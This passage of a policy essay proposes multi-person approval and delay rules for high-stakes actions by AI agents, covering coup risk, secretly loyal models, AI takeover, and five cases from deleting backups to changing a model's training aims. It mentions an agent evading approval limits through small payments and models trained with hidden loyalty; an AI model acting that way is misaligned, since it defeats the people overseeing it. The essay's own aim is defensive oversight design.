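One objection is that a leader will appoint loyal approvers. This is the most serious practical difficulty, and rotation among the leader's own staff doesn't solve it. The approvers should come from institutions that would lose power in a coup, such as a court, an opposition party or a rival company. A leader might still abolish the rule. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but think that some, including government oversight of a developer, are beyond any one person's control. They add that leaders who don't know who will end up in power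 have a reason to set limits on everyone in advance.

A hacker who impersonates the approvers could also defeat the rule, so it depends on good security. The rule doesn't address a model that is already secretly loyal, because no one files a request. Guarding against that requires approvals for changes to the model's training and audits of the finished model.

Other critics would rather train every version of a model to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asks. This works even when every approver is corrupt. The usual objection is that values fixed in a very capable model may be hard to correct if the developers chose badly. The two approaches seem compatible. Helping to cancel an election or arrest the opposition is never right, so the second premise fails and a ban is better. Designing weapons or probing a foreign network can be legitimate government work, so requiring several approvers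 makes sense for those tasks.

Some measures to prevent human coups could make a takeover by AI itself more likely. One argument is that such measures could be a mistake, since an AI takeover might be worse. A rule that lets more people see what powerful systems are doing probably reduces both risks.

### Five cases

| Action | Rule | Who must agree | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting all backups | Heightened procedure | Two people, one from outside the team | Recovery window of 30 days or more |
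| Moving a company's reserves | Heightened procedure | Two or three people, before the money leaves | One day for a new recipient |
| Closing a lone user's account | Heightened procedure, by delay alone | The user, twice | Two days, then a recovery period |
| Changing a model's core training aims | Heightened procedure with a high threshold, and a ban on some changes | People from several departments and one outsider | Weeks |
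| Isolating a network under attack | Clear-statement rule, with the instruction given in advance | One person, or the agent under a standing order | None |

**Deleting all backups** meets all five premises. It is occasionally right, colleagues can check the target, and waiting only takes up storage. If a court has ordered the company to destroy the records by a certain date, the approvers need to start early enough for the recovery window to end by then. Deleting records that a court has ordered the company to keep remains banned.

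**Moving the reserves** needs more approval beforehand, because a recipient can pass the money on within minutes and a recovery window won't bring it back. One approver should confirm the destination by calling a number already on file, not one supplied by the agent or the email requesting the payment. The delay is harder to justify if the company's bank is failing, when waiting a day could cost more than most frauds. The company can prepare for that by approving an account at a second bank in advance, so that a transfer there would still need two people but could go at once. The approval rules should apply to the running total of all transfers, or an agent could move the reserves in small payments.

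**Closing a lone user's account** can destroy years of photographs and messages, but these belong to the user. The user should have to ask explicitly for the account to be closed, then confirm the request later through a channel the agent doesn't control. The provider shouldn't ask for reasons. If the user fears that a thief has got into the account, the agent can freeze it immediately and leave closing it for later.

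**Changing a model's core training aims**, meaning what its developer trains it to value, could do the widest damage of the five. Copies of the model may serve millions of people and help to train its successors, so a mistake or a hidden loyalty could spread before anyone notices. Such changes are infrequent and training already takes a long time, so waiting a few more weeks makes little difference. Two members of the training team are poor approvers because they are likely to share the same mistaken assumption. An outside auditor should be among the approvers, and the developer should keep the old version. Training a model to be secretly loyal to an executive should be forbidden no matter how many people approve it. If a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, one person should be able to take it offline at once, which leaves time to approve the retraining properly.

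**Isolating a network under attack** may stop everybody's work, but it can be reversed in an hour, and the harm from waiting grows by the minute. A standing order should therefore let an agent do it without waiting for approval. The hard part is deciding beforehand what the order covers. A hospital can't let an agent disconnect the monitors in intensive care along with the office computers, so its staff need to list the exceptions before an attack. Reconnecting the network should need two people, because the attacker may still be inside.
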